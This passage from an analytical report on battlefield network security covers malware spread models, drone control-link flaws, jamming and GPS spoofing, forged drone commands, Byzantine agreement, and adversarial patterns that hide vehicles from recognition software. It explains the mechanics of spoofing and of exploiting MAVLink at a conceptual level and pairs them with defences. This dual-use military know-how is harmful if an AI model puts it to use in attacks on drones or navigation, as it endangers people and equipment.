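The simple formula treats every node as having the average number of neighbours. In a random network, some nodes have many more than others, and these are more likely to catch the malware and can pass it to more nodes. Farooq and Zhu derive a condition that allows for this variation. For randomly scattered nodes with one type of radio, this means replacing *k* with *k* + 1. The ratio at *c* = 0.5 then becomes 1.14, so the malware persists after all. To eliminate it, the crews would have to clean each node within an hour and three-quarters on average.

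But both versions ignore where the nodes are, which tends to exaggerate the spread. On flat ground, two neighbours of the same node have a 59 percent chance of being within range of each other. In the example, a newly infected node has on average 4.7 neighbours besides the one that infected it, but fewer than two of these are outside the infecting node's range. The malware therefore spends much of its time trying to infect nodes that already have it.

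*Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) tested this by simulating worms, programs that copy themselves from one device to another, on randomly placed Wi-Fi devices. The simulations included the rules by which nearby devices share a radio channel. Worms spread much more slowly than the standard theory predicts, and large outbreaks were less likely.

The formula also doesn't account for a network breaking apart. After the loss of a tenth of the nodes, *k* is 4.24 and the ratio at *c* = 0.4 is still 1.06, so about 6 percent of nodes should stay infected. But malware that starts in one fragment cannot reach the others by radio. At *c* = 0.5, well-connected nodes help the malware and geography helps the crews, so a planner would have to simulate the particular network to find out which effect is stronger.

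### Networks with several layers

Many military vehicles carry more than one kind of radio. *On the Secure and Reconfigurable Multi-Layer Network Design for Critical Information Dissemination* (Farooq and Zhu, 2018) models a two-layer network. Every device has a short-range radio, and a fraction *p* of them, such as armoured vehicles and ground stations, also have a second radio that usually reaches further. The second radio adds *p*² × *d* × π × *R*² to the mean number of neighbours, where *d* is the number of devices per unit area and *R* is the second radio's range. The fraction is squared because the devices at both ends of a link need the second radio.

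Suppose that two of the six nodes per square kilometre are vehicles with a second radio that reaches 1 km. Each vehicle has on average 6.3 others within range. If the enemy destroys a tenth of all nodes, the short-range layer breaks up, but each vehicle still has on average 5.7 others within range, and the vehicles can relay messages across the whole area.

The second radio also helps malware spread if it can use both layers. It raises the mean number of links per node from 4.71 to 6.81, where vehicles within 500 metres of each other share two links, one for each radio. At *c* = 0.5, the simple ratio rises from 0.94 to 1.36, so malware that the crews would eliminate with one radio would persist with two.

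Farooq and Zhu themselves modelled messages, but they used the same epidemic mathematics. A device that receives a message becomes "informed", passes the message on and later discards it to make room for newer ones. They use a threat level, δ, for the probability that an attack stops a transmission. If a share *T* of the devices with an average number of neighbours is to hold the message at any time, the network needs

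*k* ≥ 1 / ((1 − δ) × (1 − *T*)).

To keep 80 percent of such devices informed, the network needs a mean of five neighbours per device if nobody interferes and ten if attacks stop half of all transmissions. This calculation rearranges the malware formula and replaces infections with messages. A force that adds devices or range to overcome jamming therefore also raises *k*, the mean number of neighbours, on which the spread of malware depends.

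The formula also does not account for geography. It gives 2.5 neighbours per device as enough to keep 60 percent of devices informed when there are no attacks, but a single-layer network with so few neighbours would be split into fragments. A message could then reach every device in one fragment without reaching the next.

Farooq and Zhu also considered the case where each layer spreads a different message. The share of devices with both messages is the product of the two separate shares. If each message reaches 80 percent of devices, only 64 percent have both. For 80 percent to have both, each message would have to reach about 89 percent, which takes almost twice as many neighbours. However, their design method sets a separate requirement for each message instead of requiring that devices have both, so a network that meets their conditions can fall short of the original goal.

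They then looked for the cheapest combination of devices and radio range for gathering intelligence and for an encounter battle, in which two forces meet and commanders must act quickly. As the threat level rose, the cheapest network generally needed more devices, longer range or both. In the 2018 paper, the encounter battle was more expensive and used up all the available devices at a much lower threat level. In the 2017 version, it was cheaper, mainly because Farooq and Zhu had assumed that commanders would care less about power consumption in battle. The results depend too heavily on assumed prices for a commander to judge from them which mission costs more.

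### A game between an attacker and a defender

In these models the enemy destroys nodes or blocks transmissions at random. A capable enemy would choose the nodes whose loss does the most damage. *Dynamic Connectivity Game for Adversarial Internet of Battlefield Things Systems* (Abuzainab and Saad, 2017) studies such an enemy in a hierarchical network. Sensors of the same kind report to a cluster head, which is itself one of those sensors. The cluster heads report to a local sink, a more powerful node that processes the data for its area, and the local sinks report to a global sink that serves the commanders.

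The attacker compromises one node at each step, and the defender responds with one action, such as appointing a new cluster head, switching to a spare sink or deploying a new device. The attacker gains by disconnecting nodes but must use resources to find and compromise them. The defender loses from disconnected nodes, slow data delivery and the price of new equipment. Abuzainab and Saad assume that both sides know the whole network, to prepare the defender for the worst case.

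A simulation modeled 1,000 devices in five areas, each with one active local sink and one spare. When compromising a sink took little effort and both sides considered only the current step, the attacker targeted only the active sinks and disconnected an average of 141 sensors per step. When compromising a sink took enough effort, the attacker targeted cluster heads instead and disconnected an average of 62. If all 1,000 devices had equal roles in the network, losing one would hardly matter.

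Abuzainab and Saad also let both sides take later steps into account. Over five steps, this reduced the number of disconnected sensors by up to 46 percent compared with considering only the current step, and by up to 43 percent compared with an attacker who chose among the active sinks with equal probability. But when finding out which sink was active took a lot of resources, looking ahead left up to 14 percent more sensors disconnected than considering only the current step.

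Much of the 46 percent comes from the attacker, who also plans ahead in this version and spreads the attacks over less important nodes, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of the defender's planning. A real commander cannot decide how far ahead the enemy will plan. The finding about how much effort it takes to attack a sink is more useful, because a commander can spend money on protecting the few nodes that many others depend on.

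### An infected drone and its control station

A drone's ground control station is one of those nodes. In October 2026, the security researcher Nick Aleks described how an attacker could use a single infected drone to take over its station and then reach the rest of the fleet. Aleks (2026) reported an audit of six popular open-source projects in the programme of the PX4 Dev Summit, a drone software conference in Prague: Mission Planner, QGroundControl, MAVSDK, MAVProxy, MAVROS and DroneKit. Some are control station programs, and others connect such programs to drones. All six use MAVLink, a common language for drone commands and data. By default, MAVLink does not require cryptographic proof of a sender's identity (NIST, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail*).

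Aleks found what he called "the same broken trust boundary" in all six. A trust boundary is the point where a program should start checking incoming data instead of assuming they are safe. He traced 14 findings to this flaw, including two ways for an attacker to run programs on the operator's computer. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) adds that some commercial and military drones also use MAVLink, and that the infected drone can attack other drones because they already trust it to some extent. Aleks audited software, so his findings do not show how often such an attack would succeed against a military fleet in combat.

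The demonstration fits the basic idea of the epidemic models, since the malware travels over a link that exists to carry video and flight data. But it contradicts their assumption about which nodes are neighbours. An infected drone exposes a station 20 km away that accepts its data, but may not expose another unit's drone 50 metres away if that drone ignores its messages. For malware, *k* should count the nodes that accept each other's data, however far apart they are.

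The average also hides how important the station is. Suppose one station controls 50 drones, which exchange data only with it. The mean number of neighbours is just under two, so with *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4 the simple ratio is 0.49 and the malware should die out quickly. However, by the time the crew cleaned an infected station, between five and six of its drones would be infected on average. Each would have a one in five chance of infecting the station again before being cleaned. On average this produces slightly more than one new attack on the station, enough to keep the outbreak going for some time.

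The connectivity game describes this arrangement better because some of its nodes can matter far more than others. But it assumes that compromising a given node always takes the same amount of resources, whereas an infected drone can make its station easier to attack. In the simulation without lookahead, reducing the resources needed to compromise a sink from 200 units to 100 more than doubled the number of disconnected sensors. The game also treats a compromised node as lost, but an intruder who controls a station might prefer to keep it running and use it to reach the other drones.

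Aleks's findings also weaken the idea that a force can protect itself simply by using several different control programs, since all six projects had the same underlying flaw. But they point to a remedy that the simple models leave out, which is for the station to check everything a drone sends and never treat it as instructions to its own computer. The drone can then still deliver its video and position, and it is much harder for malware to cross the link.

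## Jamming, spoofing and intrusion

Jamming, spoofing and intrusion need different defences. Jamming disrupts a signal with noise, spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and intrusion is unauthorised access to a system's software or data. For example, checking every message from a drone protects the control station from malware, but it does not help if jamming prevents the station from receiving the messages.

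| Attack | What happens at the receiving end | Property it breaks | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The receiver cannot pick out the real signal | Availability | Frequency hopping, directional antennas, more power |
| Spoofing | The receiver works normally on false data | Integrity | Authentication, cross-checks with other sensors |
| Intrusion | The system runs an attacker's instructions or gives up its data | Any of the three | Checks on users and incoming data, corrected software |

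An eavesdropper transmits nothing and the receiver works as usual, but the data are no longer confidential. Encryption defends against this but does not prevent jamming.

### Jamming and the ratio of signal to noise

A receiver can use a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency. This relative strength is *S* / (*N* + *J*), where *S* is the power of the wanted signal, *N* that of the natural noise and *J* that of the jamming. All three are measured at the receiver, so the ratio depends on how far away the transmitter and the jammer are, as well as on their power.

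With a clear line of sight, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 8 km from its crew, a jammer is 2 km directly beyond the drone, and all the transmitters have equal power. The jamming reaches the drone 16 times as strong as the crew's commands. At the crew's receiver, 10 km from the jammer, the drone's video is still about one and a half times as strong as the jamming.

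However, video needs a better ratio than commands do. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the highest data rate a channel can carry without errors is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S* / (*N* + *J*)),

where *B* is the width of the channel. In a channel 10 MHz wide, video at 5 megabits per second needs a ratio of at least 0.41. Commands at 10 kilobits per second need only 0.0007, so in theory they can survive at a ratio about 600 times worse. Practical radios need more than these minimums, but a pilot can still lose the picture while the drone continues to receive commands.

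Frequency hopping makes a jammer spread its power. The two radios change channel many times a second, in a shared order that the enemy does not know. If they use 64 channels and the jammer covers them all, each channel gets a sixty-fourth of the jamming power. In the example, the jamming at the drone falls from 16 times the strength of the commands to a quarter of it. If the jammer stays on one channel, it blocks only one hop in 64, and error correction can usually recover the lost data. The enemy can respond with a more powerful jammer or one that detects each hop and retunes quickly. Hopping also takes up more of the radio spectrum, which is a problem when many friendly crews are flying at once.

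A directional antenna receives more strongly from one direction than from others. If the drone's antenna is ten times more sensitive towards its crew than towards the jammer, the jamming falls from 16 times the strength of the commands to 1.6 times. If the radio also uses frequency hopping, the commands are 40 times stronger than the jamming. But the antenna adds weight, has to stay pointed at the crew as the drone turns, and doesn't help if the jammer is in the same direction as the crew.

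Jamming also has drawbacks for the side that uses it. A powerful transmitter is easy to locate and attack. Powerful jamming across a wide range of frequencies could also disable Russia's own communications and navigation before it stopped a Ukrainian drone, according to BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), which reproduces a BBC analysis.

### How false timing produces a false position

Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 km from a receiver arrives more than 10,000 times stronger than a GPS signal. Civilian signals are also easy to imitate because they are public and unprotected, as *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) notes.

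A receiver works out its position from the time each signal takes to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. The receiver's own clock is also slightly wrong, which affects every measurement equally:

measured distance = true distance + *c* × *e*,

where *c* is the speed of light and *e* is the clock error. The receiver has to find four unknowns, namely three coordinates and *e*, so it needs at least four satellites.

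If a spoofer delays every signal by one microsecond, every measured distance grows by 300 metres. The receiver treats the whole change as clock error and calculates the same position as before. The spoofer has to shift the timing of the signals by different amounts to change the calculated position.

To push a drone east, a spoofer has to make its receiver calculate a position too far west. In a simplified case, the receiver uses two satellites, one far to the east and one far to the west. If the eastern signal arrives two microseconds late and the western one on time, the receiver places itself 300 metres too far west and sets its clock wrong by one microsecond. The autopilot then turns the drone east to correct the apparent error, which takes it off its route.

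The spoofer must also get the receiver to switch from the real signals to the false ones. A crude way is to overpower the real signals, but this may cause a sudden jump in position or signal strength that the drone can detect. *Drones in Distress* (2019) distinguishes this overt attack from a covert one, in which the attacker tries to avoid triggering the receiver's alarms. A covert attacker has to track the drone accurately and transmit at specific powers and frequencies. This is much harder against a small drone passing at a distance than against a receiver in a laboratory.

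### Authenticated signals and inertial cross-checks

An authenticated navigation signal carries proof that it came from the satellite. GPS gives military users encrypted signals whose pattern outsiders cannot predict. Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a public form of authentication. Each satellite sends navigation data with a cryptographic tag and releases the key for checking the tag a little later, so a forger gets the key too late to create a new tag with it.

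Authentication does not stop an enemy from recording genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasting them late. If the enemy records all the signals with one antenna and relays them together, the receiver calculates that antenna's position, with an extra clock error. Delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount can produce other positions. An accurate clock in the receiver helps expose the attack, because the rebroadcast signals can only arrive late.

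A drone can also check its satellite position against its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. BB.LV gives the example of a drone whose satellite receiver reports Tver while its inertial sensors put it near Pskov, several hundred kilometres away. The drone can reject the satellite signal and navigate by its inertial sensors until the signal is reliable again.

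Inertial sensors drift. A heading error of one degree puts a drone 14 km off course after 800 km, so its software has to tolerate some difference between its inertial and satellite positions. A spoofer can stay within that tolerance by shifting the satellite position slowly. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) singles out this kind of spoofing as hard to detect. Machine learning shows promise against it, but researchers have few realistic examples for training the software, and small drones have little computing power to run it.

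### Forged commands and signed ones

An enemy can also imitate the crew. In MAVLink, the drone command language that Aleks audited in several programs, an ordinary message contains the sender's number and a checksum, which is used to detect accidental damage. Neither proves who sent the message. The format is public, so anyone who can get a message onto the link can give it the crew's number and a correct checksum. A drone that checks nothing else will accept the forged message as a command.

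Message signing lets a drone reject forged commands. The drone and the station share a secret key. For each message, the sender runs the key, the contents and the time through a mathematical function and attaches six bytes of the result. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Without the key, a forger has one chance in about 281 trillion of guessing the signature. The time stamp lets the drone reject a command that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

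In MAVLink, signing adds 13 bytes to each message. The shortest routine message, which reports that a device is still working, grows from 21 bytes to 34. The extra bytes matter mainly on a link that jamming has already slowed down. Managing the keys is usually the greater burden. A crew that borrows another unit's drone cannot fly it with signing switched on unless the keys match. If the enemy captures a drone and extracts its key, every drone with the same key is at risk.

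Signing a message does not encrypt it, so an enemy can still read it. A signature also does not make the contents safe, because an infected drone holds a valid key and can sign malicious data with it.

### Cyberattacks carried by radio

Some intrusions arrive by radio, which makes electronic warfare and cyberattack harder to distinguish. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2023, describes cyberattacks in which a radio transmission carries data that disrupt the receiving system. The target could be a data bus, the shared wiring through which an aircraft's computers exchange instructions. More transmitter power would not protect the bus, because the receiver picks up the harmful message clearly.

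The office reported that "relatively simple RF [radio frequency]-enabled cyberattacks caused critical mission disruptions" during the year. It also combined two years of data on the transponders that help distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and developed a way to reproduce the effects of an attack safely on aircraft flying in exercises.

This supports GAO's point about radio receivers on weapons kept off the internet, but it does not show how often an enemy would succeed. The office did not name the systems, count the attacks or describe the disruptions. Some of the effects were reproduced for training, so testers did not necessarily break into flying aircraft each time.

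### Drone video in Iraq

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded video from American Predator drones. US forces had found the recordings on captured laptops. The video was unencrypted, and the militants had recorded it with SkyGrabber, a $26 program that saves whatever a satellite dish receives.

The militants eavesdropped on the drones' video, although the headline, *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones*, suggested an intrusion. They did not enter the aircraft or the control station, and officials had no evidence that they could take control of a drone. These facts are well established because American officials confirmed them and had the recordings. It is less clear what the militants gained. A group that saw its own house on the video could have left, but the report did not establish that any mission failed for this reason.

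The Pentagon had known about the weakness since operations in Bosnia in the 1990s but had assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. Encrypting the video would have solved the problem, but it would have required changing equipment on the aircraft and giving keys to everyone on the ground who needed to watch.

### The RQ-170 that Iran captured

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then spoofed its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

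The engineer's account is technically possible. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas tested spoofing on a small civilian helicopter drone in New Mexico, from more than half a kilometre away. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend until a safety pilot took over. But that drone relied on civilian signals, whereas a military drone should be able to use encrypted ones. Iran would have had to jam those, and spoofing would then have worked only if the aircraft fell back on civilian signals. It is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 did so.

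The intact airframe does not prove jamming and spoofing either, since a drone that loses its link or engine may also come down without breaking up. Iran published no signal recordings or flight logs that outsiders could check. It certainly obtained the aircraft, but its claim that it did so by jamming and spoofing remains unproven.

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland

In 2026, long-range Ukrainian drones bound for Russian ports and refineries repeatedly came down in NATO countries. On 7 May one exploded at an oil depot near Rēzekne in Latvia, about 40 km from Russia, and damaged four empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed "Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones". *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) called his statement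 the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia diverts drones on purpose. But the statement included no technical evidence, and Ukraine had an interest in blaming Russia for damage that Ukrainian drones had done to an ally.

Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, from three in early 2025 to 36. They could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km away, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), though Kuliesius did not explain how the range was measured. According to Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026), Russia uses these transmitters to steer Ukrainian drones off course.

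The curve of the Earth makes it doubtful that transmitters in Kaliningrad could have reached low-flying drones near Rēzekne, more than 300 km away. By the usual formula for the radio horizon, a transmitter on a 100-metre mast can reach an airliner at 10 km altitude from about 450 km away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 80 km. Marek Kohv, an Estonian security expert who has seen some of the wreckage, told the BBC that most of the drones were of a type that flies quite low. Transmitters inside Russia along the flight path could have reached them more easily.

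Kohv thinks that Russia mainly jams GPS and does not necessarily spoof it or take control of the drones. Some of them landed in random places, which would be unexpected if someone had steered them. Similarly, *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation KAS, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors from electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. It adds that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia have strayed.

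The best public evidence comes from Finland, where four drones came down in March and April. Finnish police and border guards concluded that all four came from Ukraine and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that investigators believe the drones strayed because of the weather and strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland. This supports Russian interference as a cause, but it does not show whether the interference was jamming or spoofing, let alone that Russia chose where the drones went.

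An Estonian investigation was less conclusive. A drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March, and the explosion destroyed so much of the drone that prosecutors could not establish its origin. They closed the case in October after finding no grounds to believe the incident was a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

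Weather, manufacturing faults and inertial drift could explain some incidents without enemy action. A drone flying along the Latvian border needs only a small error to cross it. The drones that reached Lithuania are harder to explain this way, because BB.LV puts two of them about 200 and 350 km from Russia's Pskov region. The reports may also be biased, since Russia may not announce drones that drift the other way and fall in unpopulated areas.

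Moscow denies the accusations, and in May its foreign ministry asked Europe for proof (Reuters, *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*, 2026). But PBS had earlier reported that Russian authorities suggested the jamming was defensive, to protect cities and military sites from Ukrainian drones. That explanation fits the evidence better than a complete denial.

A flight log could narrow the possibilities. Jamming would normally appear as a loss of the satellite position, and spoofing as a satellite position that moved away from the inertial estimate while the signal still seemed good. Even proof of spoofing would not show that Russia intended the drones to enter NATO territory, because a false position meant to protect a Russian refinery would also send a drone off course.

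Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty even if it diverted the drones by accident. Intent matters more, it argues, to whether Russia used force against those states, although knowingly ignoring the danger might be enough. After the March incidents, Russian operators should have known that drones could cross the border. Drones continued to cross, and Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, reported at least four more in Baltic airspace on one night in November.

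### Jamming compared with intrusion in Ukraine

Many analysts think jamming has mattered far more than intrusion in the war in Ukraine. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2022 that Ukraine had lost about 90 percent of the drones it used in the first months of the invasion, and that a quadcopter survived about three flights on average. In 2023 RUSI's Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds put Ukrainian losses at roughly 10,000 drones a month and found at least one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. In 2025 they reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

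These figures include drones lost to gunfire, technical faults and pilot error, so not all of the losses were due to jamming. The evidence on Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, is more specific. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its targets 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent after six weeks, as Russian forces adapted their electronic warfare.

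Changes to both armies' equipment are further evidence of jamming's effect. *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) reports that Russia fitted many attack drones with fibre-optic cables to get around Ukrainian electronic warfare. A drone that trails kilometres of cable can carry less and may snag on trees, so an army would have little reason to use one if jamming were only a nuisance.

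Disruptive cyberattacks have had much less visible effect on the battlefield. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman concluded that such attacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage afterwards. The main exception is the attack on the Viasat satellite network in the first hours of the invasion, though its military effect is disputed.

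A tally of visible damage undercounts intrusion, because intrusion is meant to stay hidden. A jammed pilot knows at once that something is wrong, while an officer whose tablet has been copying its messages to Russian intelligence may never find out. If a missile later hits that officer's headquarters, investigators may not be able to tell whether the coordinates came from the tablet, a drone or an informer. Bateman thought Russia's cyber units had probably concentrated on intelligence, but judged that this too had brought little military benefit.

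An earlier case shows why hidden effects should not be assumed to be large. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian military hackers had put malware into a copy of a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim D-30 howitzers. The malware could read messages and reveal the phone's rough location. CrowdStrike linked it to the loss of more than 80 percent of Ukraine's D-30s, but reduced the figure to 15–20 percent after the institute whose data it had used objected. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the app had caused the losses. The malware was real, but nobody showed publicly that it had guided a strike on a particular gun.

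Public evidence clearly shows that jamming has mattered more than intrusion in stopping drones and guided shells. It is less clear which has mattered more for intelligence. Intrusion may still matter considerably to a force that connects more of its equipment. Many of the small drones in Ukraine had simple radios and little data worth stealing, but an intruder in a shared data layer might see the positions of a whole division.

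### Joining cyber and electronic warfare units

American doctrine treats cyber operations and electronic warfare as connected. The US Army moved its electronic warfare specialists into its cyber branch in 2018, and under its 2021 field manual, *Cyberspace Operations and Electromagnetic Warfare*, staffs are supposed to plan both together. DOT&E also stresses the "close relationship" between the two fields and has extended its simulated enemy beyond internet-style networks to the radio spectrum. Chinese military writers proposed combining network attack with electronic warfare in the early 2000s.

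Joint planning prevents the units from disrupting each other's work. If a cyber team is reading messages from an enemy command post, jamming the post's radio also cuts off that intelligence. Jamming may instead help the team by pushing the enemy onto a second network that the team can already read. Only someone who knows about both operations can decide whether jamming or collecting intelligence is more useful at the time.

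The two kinds of work run on different timetables, however. A platoon under attack by drones needs jamming within seconds, and its commander can switch on the jammer. An intrusion may take months to prepare, works only until the enemy fixes the flaw it exploits, and often needs approval from a distant headquarters. If a combined unit applied the same approval process to both, the jamming would come too late.

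## False sensor data and misled recognition software

Attacks on integrity are hard to notice because the network keeps running normally. Besides spoofing satellite navigation, an enemy can show a sensor something false, take over the node that reports the sensor's readings, or mislead the software that interprets them.

### Four causes of a false report

Suppose the map shows a howitzer in a wood where there isn't one. A fault in the drone's camera may have distorted the image. The camera may be working properly but filming a wooden decoy. An intruder may have taken control of the drone's computer and made it report a gun that no camera recorded. Or the recognition software may have labelled an accurate image of a farm trailer as a howitzer.

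Each cause of error needs its own remedy. Replacing a faulty camera fixes the fault but doesn't expose a wooden decoy gun. A digital signature doesn't expose the decoy either, because the drone is signing a genuine image of it. An infrared camera might expose it if the barrel stays cold after the gun has supposedly fired. An operator who looks at the original image can correct the recognition software's mistake, but an intruder who controls the drone can fabricate that image too.

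Software can also look for readings that don't fit the usual pattern. Kott and colleagues expected battlefield networks to rely on this, but warned that an enemy can train the software to treat a misleading pattern as normal. For example, an enemy could drive empty lorries down the same road every night for a month and then use the road to move ammunition.

Another approach is to use the context, such as the mission, the state of the radio link and the other sensors nearby. *CAPD* (Chukkapalli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stores this information in a linked database and applies rules to it. If the link from a camera slows, the system sends greyscale video, then still pictures, and finally only the number of tanks counted by the camera's own computer. If smoke or a cover blocks the camera, the system switches to a microphone and listens for armoured vehicles.

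Chukkapalli and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a small test network but reported no detection rates. Their examples mostly involve sensors that stop providing useful data, which are easier to notice than sensors that send convincing false data. They left poisoned sensor data for later work.

### Combining readings when some are false

Data fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a target 10 km away and report 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 30.0 km. The mean is 14.0 km, so one false reading moves the estimate by 4 km. A false reading of 300 km would move it by 58 km.

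The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 10.0 km. It would stay the same however large the false reading was.

If an intruder controls two of the five sensors and makes both report 30.0 km, while the others report 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 km, the median is 10.1 km. That is one of the uncompromised readings, but an error of 100 metres can still make a shell miss a howitzer. If the intruder controls three sensors, the median is 30.0 km. The median stays within the range of the uncompromised readings only while more than half the sensors are uncompromised.

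The median resists false readings, but it is less precise than the mean when no sensor has been tampered with and the errors follow a bell curve. A large group of sensors then needs about 57 percent more members for its median to be as precise as a mean. A common compromise is to discard readings far from the median and average the rest, but an intruder who knows the cutoff can keep the false readings just inside it.

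Taking the median of several sensors' readings works equally well against broken and compromised sensors, but it doesn't help against a decoy, because five working cameras will all show the same wooden howitzer.

### Agreement among nodes that may be compromised

Using the median also requires everyone to calculate it from the same readings. A compromised drone could report 10 km to one battery and 30 km to another. Users of a central map such as Delta's normally see the same record, so the main risk is that an intruder controls the server. Nodes that exchange data directly need another way to agree on the readings.

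In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this in terms of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to the others. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. They proved that with unsigned messages, tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

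A network of three nodes cannot tolerate one compromised node. Suppose a command post sends orders to two batteries, A and B. The post orders A to fire, but B tells A that its own order was to hold. Either B is compromised and is misreporting its order, or the post is compromised and sent the batteries different orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which is true. It has to fire, because the order may be genuine. By the same reasoning, B has to hold if the post orders it to hold. A compromised post can therefore always make one battery fire while the other holds.

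A third battery solves the problem. Each battery passes the order it received to the other two and follows the majority of its three values. If one battery is compromised, the other two still each have two true copies of the order. If the post is compromised instead, all three batteries accurately pass on what they received, so they have the same three values and reach the same decision. If the values are distances or times, the batteries can use the median instead of the majority.

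The number of messages grows quickly. In the original method, four nodes need 9 messages to tolerate one compromised node, seven need 156 to tolerate two, and ten need 3,609 to tolerate three. *Sublinear Message Bounds of Authenticated Implicit Byzantine Agreement* (2023) notes that later methods need far fewer messages, but a method that makes no random choices still takes *f* + 1 rounds of communication in the worst case to tolerate *f* compromised nodes.

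The messages must also travel by separate routes, so that one compromised node can't alter every copy. To tolerate one such node, Lamport and colleagues' method requires every node to have at least three suitable neighbours. In the earlier example of a scattered radio network with a mean of 4.71 neighbours per node, about 15 percent of nodes have fewer than three.

Signatures make the problem much easier, because a battery can't misreport the command post's order without forging the post's signature, which it can't do. If the post signs both "fire" and "hold", the batteries pass the two orders to each other, see the contradiction, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as holding fire. The honest nodes can still agree on what a single sender said, however many nodes are compromised.

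But signatures don't remove the need for an honest majority when each node starts with its own reading and all must agree on one. In that case, *Sublinear Message Bounds* gives the limit as fewer than half the nodes compromised. Signatures therefore can't make the median reliable when an intruder controls three out of five sensors. They also fail if the enemy steals an honest node's key. Both methods depend on messages arriving, which jamming can prevent.

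Computers can also agree on false data. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that their method only ensures that all non-faulty computers use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. They recommended that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers.

### Printed patterns that hide vehicles

Recognition software learns from labelled images. It scores each possible object in a new image and reports those that score high enough. An adversarial pattern is a design with colours calculated to lower that score or make the software assign the wrong label. If such a pattern hid a howitzer from Ukraine's Avengers software, the operator would get no alert, though someone watching the video could still notice the gun.

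In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patterns designed to mislead software that finds cars in aerial images. They assumed the attacker had full access to the software. They first added the patterns to images digitally. A pattern on the roof reduced the software's confidence by 73 percent on average, and strips on the ground around the car reduced it by 86 percent. Random patterns of the same sizes reduced it by 29 and 21 percent, so merely covering part of the scene had some effect.

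The outdoor results, in a table that cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, come from printed patterns filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. On a side street, roof patterns reduced the software's average confidence in cars by 66 to 80 percent compared with bare cars. The strips reduced it by only 25 to 57 percent, perhaps because small placement errors matter more when the pattern isn't attached to the car. In a car park, roof patterns reduced it by 25 to 79 percent.

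The digital and outdoor figures measure confidence in slightly different ways, so subtracting one from the other would not give the exact drop. Neither figure is the share of cars that the software missed. The outdoor comparison used bare cars instead of cars with random patterns, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, were stricter about what an attacker could make. They measured the colours a particular printer could produce and designed a single two-metre decal to work on many vehicles from many heights. In simulation, against one program that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle, the decal succeeded in 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 8.2 percent for a plain grey square of the same size. Against the four programs that draw a box around each vehicle,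 the decal did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary decal of the same size.

Seen from almost directly above, the decal fooled the pixel-marking program in 69 percent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres, where the camera could no longer pick up the decal's fine detail. A reconnaissance drone would often fly higher than that.

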